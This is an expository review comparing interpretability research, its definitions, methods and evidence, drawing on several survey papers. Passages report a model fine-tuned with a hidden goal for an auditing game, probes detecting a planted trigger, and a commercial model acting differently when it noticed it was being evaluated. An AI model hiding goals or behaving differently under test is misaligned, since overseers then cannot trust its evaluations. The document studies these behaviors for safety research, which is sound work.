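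Even a careful explanation of a very small network can turn out to be incomplete. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks trained to combine elements of mathematical groups had learned a particular algorithm. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, a third team found gaps in both explanations and proposed a broader one that included both. Since these toy networks needed three rounds of analysis, a claim about everything inside a commercial model would need far stronger evidence than anyone can now produce.

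The strictest form of the claim would be a mathematical proof that a model behaves acceptably on every input of a given kind. Gross and colleagues proved bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer on an artificial task, but with great difficulty. For a model that acts in the world, a proof would also have to describe the world, and Sharkey and colleagues doubt that anyone could formalize an arbitrarily complex environment.

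### Measures of success and missing baselines

By early 2025, interpretability research had produced few tools that made the most capable AI systems safer in practice. Developers still trained, tested, monitored and debugged models mainly with techniques that do not depend on understanding the models' internals. Sharkey and colleagues attribute this partly to disagreement about the field's purpose. Some researchers want to understand networks for its own sake, while others count only measurable progress on a practical task as success. Without a shared goal, the field has no shared measure of success, and critics have accused interpretability researchers of judging their tools by standards they set themselves.

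Krishnan made a more basic objection in 2020. People usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as fairness or safety. If they treat the lack of an explanation as the problem, they assume one solution and overlook others. For example, a bank may worry that its model rejects qualified applicants from one neighborhood. Explaining the model's internals might help, but so might comparing its decisions across neighborhoods, changing its training data or replacing it with a simple formula.

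Critics also complain that papers leave these alternatives out. A method may look successful because its inventors compared it only with other interpretability methods. Sharkey and colleagues accept this criticism and want researchers to compare their methods with alternatives in every safety application. They warn that a missing or misleading comparison can misdirect later safety work.

Sharkey and colleagues do not think, however, that interpretability methods must always outperform the alternatives, since an interpretable method might offer other advantages or work alongside one that performs better. If interpretability methods are already close to the alternatives, further progress could put them ahead, especially on problems where understanding should help most. They expect these to be auditing, debugging and monitoring. Most of machine learning focuses on changing what models do, and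 interpretability is perhaps the only area that tries to understand how they do it.

This is a reasonable defense of continuing the research, but it only partly answers Krishnan. Someone who wants a fair lending model still has no reason to start with its internals. Krishnan's objection is weaker for hidden deception, because the concern is partly about what happens inside the model, and a model that deceives well would pass tests of its outputs. The defense also depends on interpretability methods performing nearly as well as their competitors, which researchers can measure.

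A model's internals alone may not determine what an explanation means. Sharkey and colleagues cite Smart and Kasirzadeh, who argue that whether an interpretation is useful or correct can depend on how people develop and use the model. For example, researchers looking for a representation of fairness need to know which definition of fairness applies, because the same data can support different conclusions under different definitions.

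### Company influence and a false claim

Companies fund much of the field and produce many of its results. But compared with universities, they publish more selectively, more often have a financial interest in the conclusions, and may reveal less about their work. Sharkey and colleagues warn that selective openness can mislead people, and that companies could use interpretability to serve their own interests at the expense of safety.

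Sharkey and colleagues give an example from 2023, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz submitted evidence to a committee of the UK's House of Lords. The firm wrote that advocates of safety rules often call AI models black boxes, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. Sharkey and colleagues call the claim false and describe it as using modest progress to lobby against regulation.

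Such claims matter because governments might rely on interpretability. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and internal records could help investigators find which features of an input led to an incident. European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Interpretability tools might also find copyrighted works that a model has memorized. All of these uses depend on solving open technical problems, so a legislator who believed the firm's statement could write rules that nobody can follow, or decide that no rules are necessary.

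### Later comparisons with simpler methods

Since January 2025, researchers have run more of the comparisons that Sharkey and colleagues asked for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes built on the autoencoders' latents, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result counts against sparse autoencoders more than against the study of model internals in general, because a linear probe also uses the model's activations.

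Steering is a harder test, because its main competitor needs no access to the model's internals at all. To make a steering vector, researchers write k pairs of texts, one showing the behavior they want and the other its opposite. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that abandons good advice as soon as a patient objects. In each pair, one text sticks to the original assessment and the other gives in. The researchers run both through the model, record the activations at one layer, and average the differences:

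v = (1/k) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

While the model writes its answer, they add this vector to the residual stream h at every step:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. The obvious alternative to steering is to write "do not change sound medical advice to please the patient" in the prompt. Barez and colleagues, citing the 2025 benchmark AxBench, report that prompting often outperforms methods that change the model's activations or weights. This agrees with the expectation that control would not be interpretability's strongest use. Steering vectors also often work less well on related tasks than on the ones used to make them, which suggests that they partly capture the wording of the examples.

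Prompting has weaknesses too. Models follow instructions less reliably in long conversations, and a prompt doesn't change the underlying model, so an attacker who gets around the prompt can use the model as it was. Filters that block dangerous questions or answers also leave the model unchanged, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove them. A comparison on short, cooperative conversations is therefore weak evidence of which method would withstand an attacker.

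In the comparisons on steering and harmful requests, the researchers knew in advance what they wanted to find or change. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set a task closer to a real audit. They fine-tuned a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams who did not know the goal to discover it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behavior. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Access to more than the outputs evidently helped, but sparse autoencoders were only one of the methods that worked, and four teams are too few to rank them.

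Anthropic has also used interpretability on a commercial model. According to its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's abilities and safety tests, the model behaved differently when it noticed signs of an evaluation. A good test result might therefore mean only that the model had recognized the test. Researchers found a steering vector that suppressed this awareness and examined the model's behavior with the vector applied. Barez and colleagues point out that this did not fully explain how the model recognizes a test. But it did change the test conditions in a way that another prompt might not, since the model could treat the prompt itself as a sign of evaluation.

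Developers are starting to use AI agents to investigate other models, and they can give these agents interpretability tools. One such tool is the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But Karvonen and colleagues found in 2026 that current tools of this kind gave the agents no clear advantage. An agent can already learn a great deal just by asking well-chosen questions and studying the answers.

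### Pragmatic and ambitious research

These results have sharpened a disagreement about what the field should do next. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for *pragmatic interpretability*. In their view, researchers can help make powerful future systems safe without fully understanding a model. They argued that researchers should choose *proxy tasks*, which can be studied on today's models and resemble problems they expect to matter later. For example, finding a planted goal is a proxy for finding one that arises by itself. Researchers should then, they argued, use whatever works, including prompting and other methods that ignore the model's internals.

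Leo Gao defended *ambitious interpretability* the same year. It aims to reverse-engineer a model completely, because a partial explanation cannot rule out a hidden failure in the unexplained part. Gao accepts that current methods fail the strictest tests, so he proposes starting with looser measures, improving the methods until they do well, and then tightening the standard. One measure is whether people can use a feature's description to predict when it will be active. Another is whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behavior, without loss of performance.

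The two programs correspond roughly to the two goals compared earlier. Researchers who expect good monitors to be enough can work pragmatically, but those who think safety will require showing that something is absent from a model need something close to the ambitious program. A successful steering vector does little to settle which program is better, because ambitious researchers do not deny that partial understanding can be useful. A completely explained toy model also does little to settle it, because pragmatic researchers object that the same work on a frontier model may take too many resources or come too late.

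Some projects belong to both. Barez and colleagues mention models designed to be easier to interpret, such as the weight-sparse transformers that Gao worked on at OpenAI. Changing how a model is built is an engineering decision, but it can help researchers explain the model fully.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also focus on practical uses. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, they complain that existing reviews mostly treat mechanistic interpretability as an observational science. They sort more than 200 papers by how researchers find the relevant part of a model and how they then change it to improve the model's alignment, abilities or efficiency. The complaint fits the primer better than it fits the open-problems paper, much of which is about applications. Putting location before steering also assumes that finding a component helps people change it, which research on editing facts gives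 some reason to doubt.

### Does understanding make models safer?

Barez and colleagues center their 2026 review on this question. They observe that many interpretability researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and they call this assumption "largely untested". For each method, they ask what it lets people do and whether people could do it equally well without the method. Bereska and Gavves had listed many ways interpretability might help, whereas Barez and colleagues ask for evidence that it does.

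Changes to the training data are among the strongest alternatives to interpretability methods. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models remained resistant to relearning the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. This approach doesn't require an explanation of how the model works, but it is expensive, and a model with internet access might look up the missing information.

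Barez and colleagues divide current research into six orientations and rate each one. The table gives two of their ratings, for how well the work scales to large models and how well it would work if the model were trying to deceive the researchers.

| Orientation | Aim | Scales to large models | Withstands deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Useful safety measures without full understanding | High | Medium |
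| Ambitious | A complete causal account of the model | Low | High |
| Developmental | A scientific account of how training forms mechanisms | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predicting and shaping behavior during training | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | High | Low |
| Automated | Finding and explaining mechanisms with little human labor | Medium | Low |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. The high rating for ambitious work seems to reflect what a complete explanation would offer if one existed, since results so far come mainly from small models in controlled settings.

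Developmental research and research across time both follow a model through training, but for different reasons. Developmental researchers try to explain the process mathematically. One tool, the *local learning coefficient*, estimates a model's effective complexity and can distinguish two models that fit the training data equally well. Researchers who work across time want to intervene before a problem develops. In 2026 Wang and colleagues identified internal features associated with misalignment that sometimes revealed it before behavioral tests did. Both kinds of research need copies of the model from many points in training, which outsiders can rarely get.

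Introspective research asks models to explain their own answers, which anyone can do with a chatbot. Language models learn from human explanations, so they can give a plausible reason that has nothing to do with their own computation, and they may change it when someone rephrases the question. Barez and colleagues consider self-reports useful for suggesting hypotheses, but not for establishing that a model has no hidden goal. They want researchers to check the reports by intervention. If a model says it relied on a particular fact, altering that fact in its activations should change the answer.

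Automated methods can label millions of features, but an error in the program that writes the labels can affect all of them. To catch such errors, people could review a random sample, perhaps 5 percent, without knowing which labels the automatic checks had flagged. This safeguard depends on how well reviewers can recognize wrong labels, which can sound as convincing as right ones.

Barez and colleagues also list ways interpretability could make things worse. They share Bereska and Gavves's worries about false confidence and help for attackers, and add that a steering vector or monitor can stop working on unfamiliar inputs without any visible sign. Money spent on interpretability also can't go to other safeguards. They therefore recommend using interpretability alongside behavioral tests and other protections, and estimating how much safety an expensive project would add before funding it.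 In most cases, they would let developers deploy a model without a complete explanation of it if it meets a well-defined practical standard, with exceptions for high-stakes uses.

They leave open whether interpretability will always be necessary. Better training might eventually prevent the failures that researchers now have to investigate by examining a model's internals, but people who work on AI safety disagree about whether it will. For the near term, Barez and colleagues expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable for diagnosing failures that behavioral tests miss. The evidence in their review does not support a claim that strong. The probes that detected the planted trigger show that a model's activations can reveal something its outputs do not, but the probes worked without any explanation of the underlying mechanism.

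## What counts as mechanistic: the definitions compared

The probes that detected the planted trigger needed no account of a mechanism, so it is fair to ask whether they were mechanistic interpretability at all. The answer depends on the definition. In *Mechanistic?*, from October 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted the term's uses into four senses:

- In the *narrow technical* sense, it covers research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms.
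- In the *broad technical* sense, it covers any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights.
- In the *narrow cultural* sense, it covers whatever one particular community of researchers produces.
- In the *broad cultural* sense, it covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

A causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables, the causes, into others, the effects, such as z = 2x in the earlier network with one hidden unit. To count as mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, research must give causal evidence about something between the input and the output. Changing a word in the prompt and recording the new answer is a causal experiment, but it doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't examine the internals. The trigger probes do examine the internals, but they show only a correlation, so they count in the broad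 technical sense and not in the narrow one.

### How the word changed its meaning

When Olah coined the term in 2020, he was working on image classifiers, which then dominated machine learning. At that year's ICML, a major machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the leading language-processing conferences. Researchers usually explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction, but they had begun to distrust these maps. Barez and colleagues note that some saliency methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, and that others react to input changes that don't affect the model. Olah has said he chose the new term to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency.

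That distinction marked a new way of working in computer vision, but not in research on language models, which the Circuits researchers took up in 2021. Language-processing researchers had only occasionally borrowed saliency maps. They worked mostly with the geometry of representations, attention patterns, probes and individual neurons, all of which mechanistic interpretability researchers use today. They had held their own interpretability workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and their main association gave the subject a conference track in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers' work on induction heads as new because it explained how pairs of attention heads interact, while earlier studies had described heads one at a time. But they see the newcomers' goals and methods as a direct continuation of existing research.

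But many people in the second community came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether. They came because they believed that language models might threaten human existence and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, in case the results helped others build dangerous systems. Many language-processing researchers did not know the community existed.

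Nanda's 2022 guide for newcomers shows how hard it had become to define the field by its methods. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to Meng et al.'s 2022 paper on editing facts, but he didn't class the paper itself as mechanistic. Vig et al. and Geiger et al. had both applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Olah had meant the word "mechanistic" to exclude gradient-based attribution methods such as saliency maps, but gradient-based attribution later became a mechanistic tool in the form of attribution patching.

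Once the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, the older community complained in public. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that a paper on controlling models through their representations had failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". But charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI risk, had given the newer community millions of dollars in grants, and students were asking to work on mechanistic interpretability by name. Language-processing researchers began to use the label for their own work, and it came to cover nearly all interpretability research.

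Saphra and Wiegreffe took part in the history they tell, since both had published in the older tradition. Much of their evidence for the conflict comes from social media posts, and they judge which community a paper belongs to by its lead authors' backgrounds and connections. The dates of the earlier methods are easier to check, and they support the complaint about missing citations.

### Where the reviews draw the line

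Bereska and Gavves contrast mechanistic interpretability with three other paradigms. Behavioral research compares a model's inputs with its outputs. Attributional research uses gradients to trace a prediction back to parts of the input. Concept-based research searches the model's representations for a high-level idea, such as honesty. Mechanistic research starts with the model's components and tries to find the exact causal steps between input and output. In their view, it differs from the others chiefly because it aims to reverse-engineer the whole computation and is strongly motivated by AI safety.

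This definition includes ambition and motivation, which are traits of researchers rather than methods. If a linguist and a safety researcher ran the same patching experiment, only the safety researcher's work would clearly qualify, so the definition is close to the narrow cultural sense. In practice, Bereska and Gavves apply it more loosely. They assign probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's representations, to the concept-based paradigm, but also list them among the mechanistic methods. They call the difference between mechanistic probing and other probing "a nuanced distinction rather than a clear-cut line".

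Sharkey and colleagues use "mechanistic interpretability" for work that investigates "the mechanisms underlying neural network generalization". They describe three threads in the history of interpretability. In the first, researchers built models that people could read directly, such as small decision trees. In the second, as networks grew, researchers asked why a model had made a particular decision. In the third, mechanistic interpretability, they ask how a model solves a general class of problems.

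This boundary concerns the scope of a finding, not the kind of evidence behind it. Sharkey and colleagues include probes and sparse dictionary learning without requiring an intervention. They also treat concept-based interpretability as one of two routes within the field, while Bereska and Gavves treat it as a neighboring approach. Taken literally, Sharkey and colleagues' definition would make Anthropic's attribution graphs a doubtful case, because each graph explains one prediction on one prompt, which answers the second thread's question. To make a claim about generalization, a researcher would have to show that the same units play the same role on other prompts.

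Papers by Geiger, Mueller and their colleagues propose a much stricter definition. As Saphra and Wiegreffe report it, an explanation is mechanistic only if it gives a complete causal pathway from the model's input to its output, through the representations in between. The induction head fails this test. Given "ABABA", the head helps predict "B", but a complete account must also explain how the model recognizes a repeating pattern of two tokens, and how it gets from attending to the right place to producing "B". Most early work in the field fails too, and in 2024 few researchers had adopted the definition. The indirect-object circuit would probably fail as well, because it depends on feedforward blocks that nobody explained.

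Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reach a similar standard from the philosophy of science. They require an explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation explains only the network, which turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token. A chatbot is a larger system that also picks tokens from those probabilities and may search the web or call other models. Explaining a chatbot's answer by reading its written reasoning is therefore not mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that this condition reflects how the field happened to develop, since researchers could also look for causal mechanisms in whole systems.

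An *ontic* explanation refers only to things that exist. In one of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's counterexamples, a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether. The condition is harder to apply to a network, because nobody can observe a feature directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on the *no miracles argument*, which philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. If a theory keeps making accurate new predictions, it would be a miracle if the things it describes were not at least roughly real. By the same reasoning, researchers can believe in a feature when explanations based on it accurately predict the activations at each layer and interventions on it have the expected effects. This is a demanding test for sparse autoencoders, since autoencoders from two training runs can describe the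 same activations with different latents.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation gives a continuous chain from cause to effect "without any unexplained gaps". Three familiar kinds of explanation fall short:

- **A correlation:** ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks.
- **A purpose:** the heart exists to pump blood.
- **A general law:** a metal rod gets longer in the heat because all metals expand when heated.

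Ayonrinde and Jaburi would accept that heat lengthens the rod by making its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them.

An explanation is *falsifiable* if an experiment could prove it wrong. For example, "this head copies whatever name it attends to" is false if the head attends to "Mary" and promotes "John". "This layer helps with nuance" is so vague that almost no result could contradict it.

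The ban on gaps is the hardest condition to apply. Even the account of the rod has a gap. Stronger vibration moves atoms apart only because the forces between them resist squeezing more than stretching, and the account leaves this out. Whether an explanation needs that detail depends on who is asking. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, arguing that people can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision and that the right level depends on their goals. "No gaps" must then mean no gaps at that level, so two researchers with different goals could disagree about whether the same explanation is mechanistic.

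Their condition does detect mismatches in the intermediate steps, which the usual faithfulness score misses. Wang and colleagues measured whether the indirect-object circuit produced the same result as the full model, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *behavioral* faithfulness. *Explanatory* faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match. Suppose one explanation of clock arithmetic is that the model looks up a memorized answer, and another is that it rotates a point around a circle. Both predict that 9 plus 5 gives 2, but they predict different activations along the way, and at most one can match the model at every layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition in a small network as meeting this standard. They say that some other explanations match less well, and that substituting them for part of the model changes its performance.

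Barez and colleagues set a lower bar, which doesn't require a complete chain. They require a mechanistic analysis to engage with a model's internals, such as its intermediate representations, individual components or learned parameters, and to support a causal claim by intervening, for example through ablation, patching or steering. This is close to the narrow technical sense described by Saphra and Wiegreffe, and Saphra is also a coauthor of this review. But later in the review, they define the field more loosely as examining a model's internal computations in relation to its behavior, without mentioning intervention.

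### Six hard cases

*Influence functions* estimate how a model would have changed if a particular training example had been given more or less weight. A *concept bottleneck model* has to compute its output from concepts that people chose in advance. For example, a bird classifier might score a photograph for "hooked beak" and "red wings", then name the species from those scores.

The table applies each definition to all six cases. "Probably" marks a verdict that seems to follow from a definition but that the source paper does not state.

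| Case | Bereska and Gavves | Sharkey and colleagues | End-to-end definition | Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Both ways: a concept-based technique that they also list as a mechanistic method | Yes, if it finds something that holds across many inputs | Probably no: a correlation is not a causal pathway | No: a correlation | No: it shows only what someone can decode |
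| The probe's direction, used to change behavior | Probably no: they call this concept-based "representation engineering" | Yes: they include directions and subspaces | Probably no: one link in the chain | Probably no: a cause and an effect with gaps between them | Yes: it involves internals and an intervention |
| Induction head | Yes: a recurring circuit | Yes: a general procedure | No: one component of the pathway | Probably only as part of a fuller account | Yes: researchers have removed such heads and measured the effect |
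| Labeled sparse-autoencoder latent | Yes: an observational method | Yes: a search for directions that generalize | Probably no: a label is not a pathway | Probably no: the label gives no causal chain | Unclear: they class the tool as mechanistic, but a label involves no intervention |
| Influence functions | Probably yes: they list a study of them among methods that observe a model | No: they belong with early work on sensitivity to training data | Probably no: the explanation starts from the training data | Probably no: no chain of steps inside the model | No: they credit the training data and bypass the internal computation |
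| Concept bottleneck model | Probably no: it starts from human concepts | No: interpretable by design | Probably only if someone also explains the layers around the bottleneck | Probably no: they treat interpretability by design as a separate variety | Arguably yes: people can alter a concept and watch the output change |

No case qualifies under every definition. The induction head comes closest, and part of the disagreement about it depends on the model. In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, which had no feedforward blocks, the two heads account for most of how the repeated token leads to the raised score, but in a large model the same heads are surrounded by layers that nobody has explained.

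The first two rows differ only in what the researcher does next. That step matters for three tests that Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow from Harding to judge whether activations represent a property. The activations must contain information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the model to be wrong about the property in a predictable way. For example, if the activations represent a text's language, patching in those from a French sentence should make the model treat an English sentence as French. Probing alone addresses only the first test, but intervening along the probe's direction can address the other two. Even if the activations pass all three tests, the researcher may not know how the model identified the text as French.

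Barez and colleagues treat sparse autoencoder latents inconsistently. Their comparison of methods classes sparse autoencoders as mechanistic, but they warn elsewhere that many of the extracted features may be illusory or have no causal role. By their second criterion, a latent that has been labelled but not tested by intervention should be outside the mechanistic category, as a plain probe is.

Influence functions fail for the opposite reason. They support causal claims, since they estimate what different training would have done, but they reveal little about the steps a finished model takes. Barez and colleagues exclude all methods that trace behavior to training data from mechanistic interpretability because many of them use gradients or text searches rather than intermediate representations. This is debatable for influence functions, because the calculation uses the model's learned parameters,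 which appear in the first criterion. Barez and colleagues still give these methods a long chapter, partly because researchers increasingly combine them with mechanistic analysis, for instance by examining a model's internals to guess where a behavior came from and then searching the training data to check.

Concept bottleneck models allow unusually clean interventions, such as setting "hooked beak" to zero and seeing whether the classifier predicts a different species. But the designers chose that concept, so finding it doesn't show what the network would have learned on its own. The bottleneck also doesn't show how the earlier layers detect a beak in the pixels. Some newer versions let extra information through the bottleneck to improve accuracy, so part of the decision may no longer depend on the named concepts. Barez and colleagues suggest these models for cases where people know which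 concepts matter. For safety research, where the concern is often a failure nobody has thought of, they favor methods that can discover concepts.

### What depends on the choice

The choice of definition affects what people read. If mechanistic interpretability is what one community does, its literature begins around 2020 and a newcomer can reasonably start there. If it is any causal study of a network's internals, the newcomer also needs the language-processing papers that first used activation patching. Barez and colleagues trace the field's history back further, to researchers who extracted simple rule-following machines from recurrent networks in the early 1990s.

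Researchers who skip the older papers not only fail to credit them but may also have to rediscover the problems they describe. In 2018 and 2019, language-processing researchers found that many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A probe's score on its own could therefore be close to meaningless, so they responded with baselines and simpler probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many of the old criticisms also apply to today's linear probes and sparse autoencoders.

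A definition also affects how readers understand a result, because when a paper calls its finding mechanistic, they may think that somebody has found a mechanism. Barez and colleagues stress that changing a behavior by intervening is a much weaker achievement than identifying the mechanism that produces it. For example, the steering vector for the medical assistant could make the model hold firm without revealing why it gave in before. The risk that readers will confuse the two achievements is the best argument for a strict definition. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic interpretability research now rarely refers to causality, so readers can't assume from the label that anyone tested a cause.

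A strict definition has drawbacks too. The end-to-end definition excludes induction heads, which are the field's standard teaching example and probably the most studied circuit in any language model. It admits so little work that it is a poor basis for a reading list or a workshop. Researchers also need correlations to decide where to intervene, which is why Barez and colleagues cover probes at length despite ruling that a plain probe isn't mechanistic. Some uses, such as monitoring for deception, don't require knowing the cause.

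Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they attach no value to the word "mechanistic" and only want to avoid "calling daffodils tulips". They expect concept-based research and the study of written reasoning to be useful under their own names. But funders and students do value the word. If everyone adopted the strict definition, people doing useful correlational work could find it harder to get grants, and they would have a reason to describe that work as more causal than it is. A loose label also has social benefits. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with the field's popularity, and they want the two communities to work together because both are curious about the tools they use.

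The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A loose definition does little harm when organizers use it to decide who may speak at a workshop, but much more when researchers use it to decide what evidence a claim needs. The evidence should depend on the wording of the claim, whatever the field is called. A researcher who says that a latent is active on French text has to test that label on new texts. A researcher who says that the model uses the latent when it chooses French words has to change the latent and measure the effect on those words. A claim that this is how the model translates into French needs something close to the complete chain that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe.

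## The methods and conclusions the reviews share

The five reviews define the field differently but teach many of the same methods. The table shows how much attention each review gives to ten of them. "Full" means the method has its own section or headed passage, or is central to the review's procedures. "Part" means the review discusses the method under another heading. A dash means the review mentions it only in passing or not at all.

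| Method | Bereska and Gavves | Ferrando and colleagues | Rai and colleagues | Mueller and colleagues | Sharkey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Logit lens | Full | Full | Full | – | – |
| Direct logit attribution | – | Full | Part | – | – |
| Ablation and patching | Full | Full | Full | Full | Part |
| Circuit discovery | Full | Full | Full | Part | Full |
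| Sparse autoencoders | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Automated labeling | Full | Part | Part | – | Part |
| Steering | Part | Full | Part | Part | Part |
| Causal abstraction | Full | Full | – | Full | Part |
| Training dynamics | Full | – | Part | – | Part |

All five reviews discuss four core methods: probing, ablation and patching, circuit discovery, and sparse autoencoders. Each method gets full coverage in at least four of the reviews. All five also discuss steering, but mostly as a way to use a direction that another method has found.

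The gaps largely reflect how the reviews are organized. Mueller and colleagues sort studies by unit and Sharkey and colleagues by problem, so neither needed a section on the logit lens. Ferrando and colleagues derive direct logit attribution from their formula for the residual stream, while Bereska and Gavves list the logit lens and its variants but leave out direct logit attribution. Training dynamics is one of Bereska and Gavves's three branches of research, but it has no obvious place in Ferrando and colleagues' primer, whose two families of techniques both start from a fully trained model.

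### Conclusions that most of them share

All five groups think single neurons are often poor units of explanation. Ferrando and colleagues write that most neurons respond to apparently unrelated inputs, and Bereska and Gavves agree. Rai and colleagues suspect that such polysemantic neurons hide features that different models have in common. Mueller and colleagues warn that a search over neurons misses concepts spread across many of them, and Sharkey and colleagues make a similar criticism of all the components defined by the architecture.

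The primer also explains why researchers tried neurons first. In a network that only multiplies matrices, someone could rotate the hidden activations with a matrix O and undo the rotation in the next step:

xW₁W₂ = (xW₁O)(O⁻¹W₂)

The output stays the same although the hidden numbers have changed, so there is no reason to expect a single hidden number to be more meaningful than a mixture of them. A nonlinear function between the two steps, such as ReLU, breaks this symmetry and makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful. Feedforward blocks contain such a function, so their neurons were a sensible first guess for meaningful units.

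The reviews also agree that correlation is not enough, though Sharkey and colleagues accept it when the goal is only to monitor a model. The primer by Ferrando and colleagues and the review by Bereska and Gavves both caution that an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. The primer cites an experiment in which Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech from a model's activations and found that the model became much worse at predicting text. This intervention gave evidence that the model uses the information, which a probe alone could not do. Mueller and colleagues build their whole survey around interventions.

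Most of the reviews insist that researchers test their explanations. Rai and colleagues put an evaluation step in every workflow, and Sharkey and colleagues make validation one of the three steps of reverse engineering. Bereska and Gavves warn that researchers who rely on intuition mistake hypotheses for conclusions. One of their examples is *contrast-consistent search*, Burns and colleagues' method for finding what a model takes to be true without labeled examples. It looks for a direction in the model's activations that marks one of a statement and its negation as true and the other as false. Farquhar and colleagues later showed that arbitrary features can satisfy this condition as well as knowledge does. In practice, the method often found a different prominent feature of the text, and the result depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

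Such failures are hard to catch because evaluation is weak, which Bereska and Gavves call a central challenge. Nobody knows the true mechanisms of most models, so they recommend testing methods on artificial networks whose mechanisms are known. Tracr produces such networks by translating a written program into transformer weights. When researchers compare sparse autoencoders, a good reconstruction score can hide a large effect on the model. Ferrando and colleagues cite one study in which reconstruction errors accounted for only 1 to 15 percent of the variation in activations, and another in which such errors changed the model's predictions much more than random noise did.

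Scale is the last concern the reviews share. Bereska and Gavves divide it into the size of the model, the difficulty of the task, the share of behavior explained and the time an analysis takes. The other reviews stress different parts of this list. Ferrando and colleagues note that ACDC needs too many runs to be practical on large models, Mueller and colleagues compare how much computation each kind of unit requires, and Sharkey and colleagues worry about carefully selected tasks. Researchers have made more progress on size than on the rest. They have trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, but Anthropic's attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on only a minority of prompts.

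### Where they disagree

The dispute over what counts as a feature affects how researchers judge a sparse autoencoder. If features must be interpretable, a latent that people can't interpret is a failure of the autoencoder, but otherwise it may be a correct discovery. Bereska and Gavves cite research on image changes that fool a classifier but are too small for people to see. One interpretation is that the network has learned real patterns that mean nothing to humans. Those patterns are features under Bereska and Gavves's definition but not under the primer's, which includes only properties that people can interpret. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Olah would also include properties that people can't interpret.

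The reviews also differ on whether the aim is complete understanding. Bereska and Gavves want to specify a network's entire computation. The primer has the smaller goal of explaining a prediction by finding which parts of the model produced it and what information they carried. Mueller and colleagues say that the right unit of analysis, and so the right kind of explanation, depends on the researcher's goal. Sharkey and colleagues likewise say that monitoring a model for deception requires far less understanding than claiming that it could never deceive.

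The reviews' sharpest difference on safety is over research that makes models more capable. Bereska and Gavves want the field to keep its norm of not advancing AI capabilities, and to study how systems behave in the worst case before the average one. Ferrando and colleagues mention safety and fairness, but also hope that understanding models will help improve them. Sharkey and colleagues list cheaper training and faster models among the field's goals. A study of attention heads that led to a way to halve the cost of training would meet one of those goals, but Bereska and Gavves would have to weigh it as a risk.

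### Did the reviews record a consensus or create one?

The shared methods are older than the reviews. Bereska and Gavves describe the review by Ferrando and colleagues as concurrent work, and vice versa, which suggests that neither group took its list of methods from the other. However, both lists rest on the same publications, including the toy model of superposition, the indirect-object circuit and ACDC, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be. Some of the shared criticism also comes from an earlier source, the 2022 survey by Räuker and colleagues, which Bereska and Gavves cite repeatedly when they complain about selective examples, inconsistent human judgments and missing benchmarks.

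The reviews' authors were also fairly connected. In his acknowledgements, Bereska thanks Jannik Brinkmann, second author on the mediation survey, and Arthur Conmy, who coauthored the open-problems paper. Barez's coauthors on the 2026 review include Ziyu Yao, who worked on the practical review, and Stella Biderman and Mor Geva, who contributed to the open-problems paper.

Later papers provide some evidence of the reviews' influence. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) take their definition of the field from the open-problems paper by Sharkey and colleagues, quoting its phrase about the mechanisms underlying generalization. They also divide interpretability into three approaches much like the three historical threads in that paper. But they say that true mechanistic interpretability requires causal intervention, a condition that Sharkey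 and colleagues do not impose.

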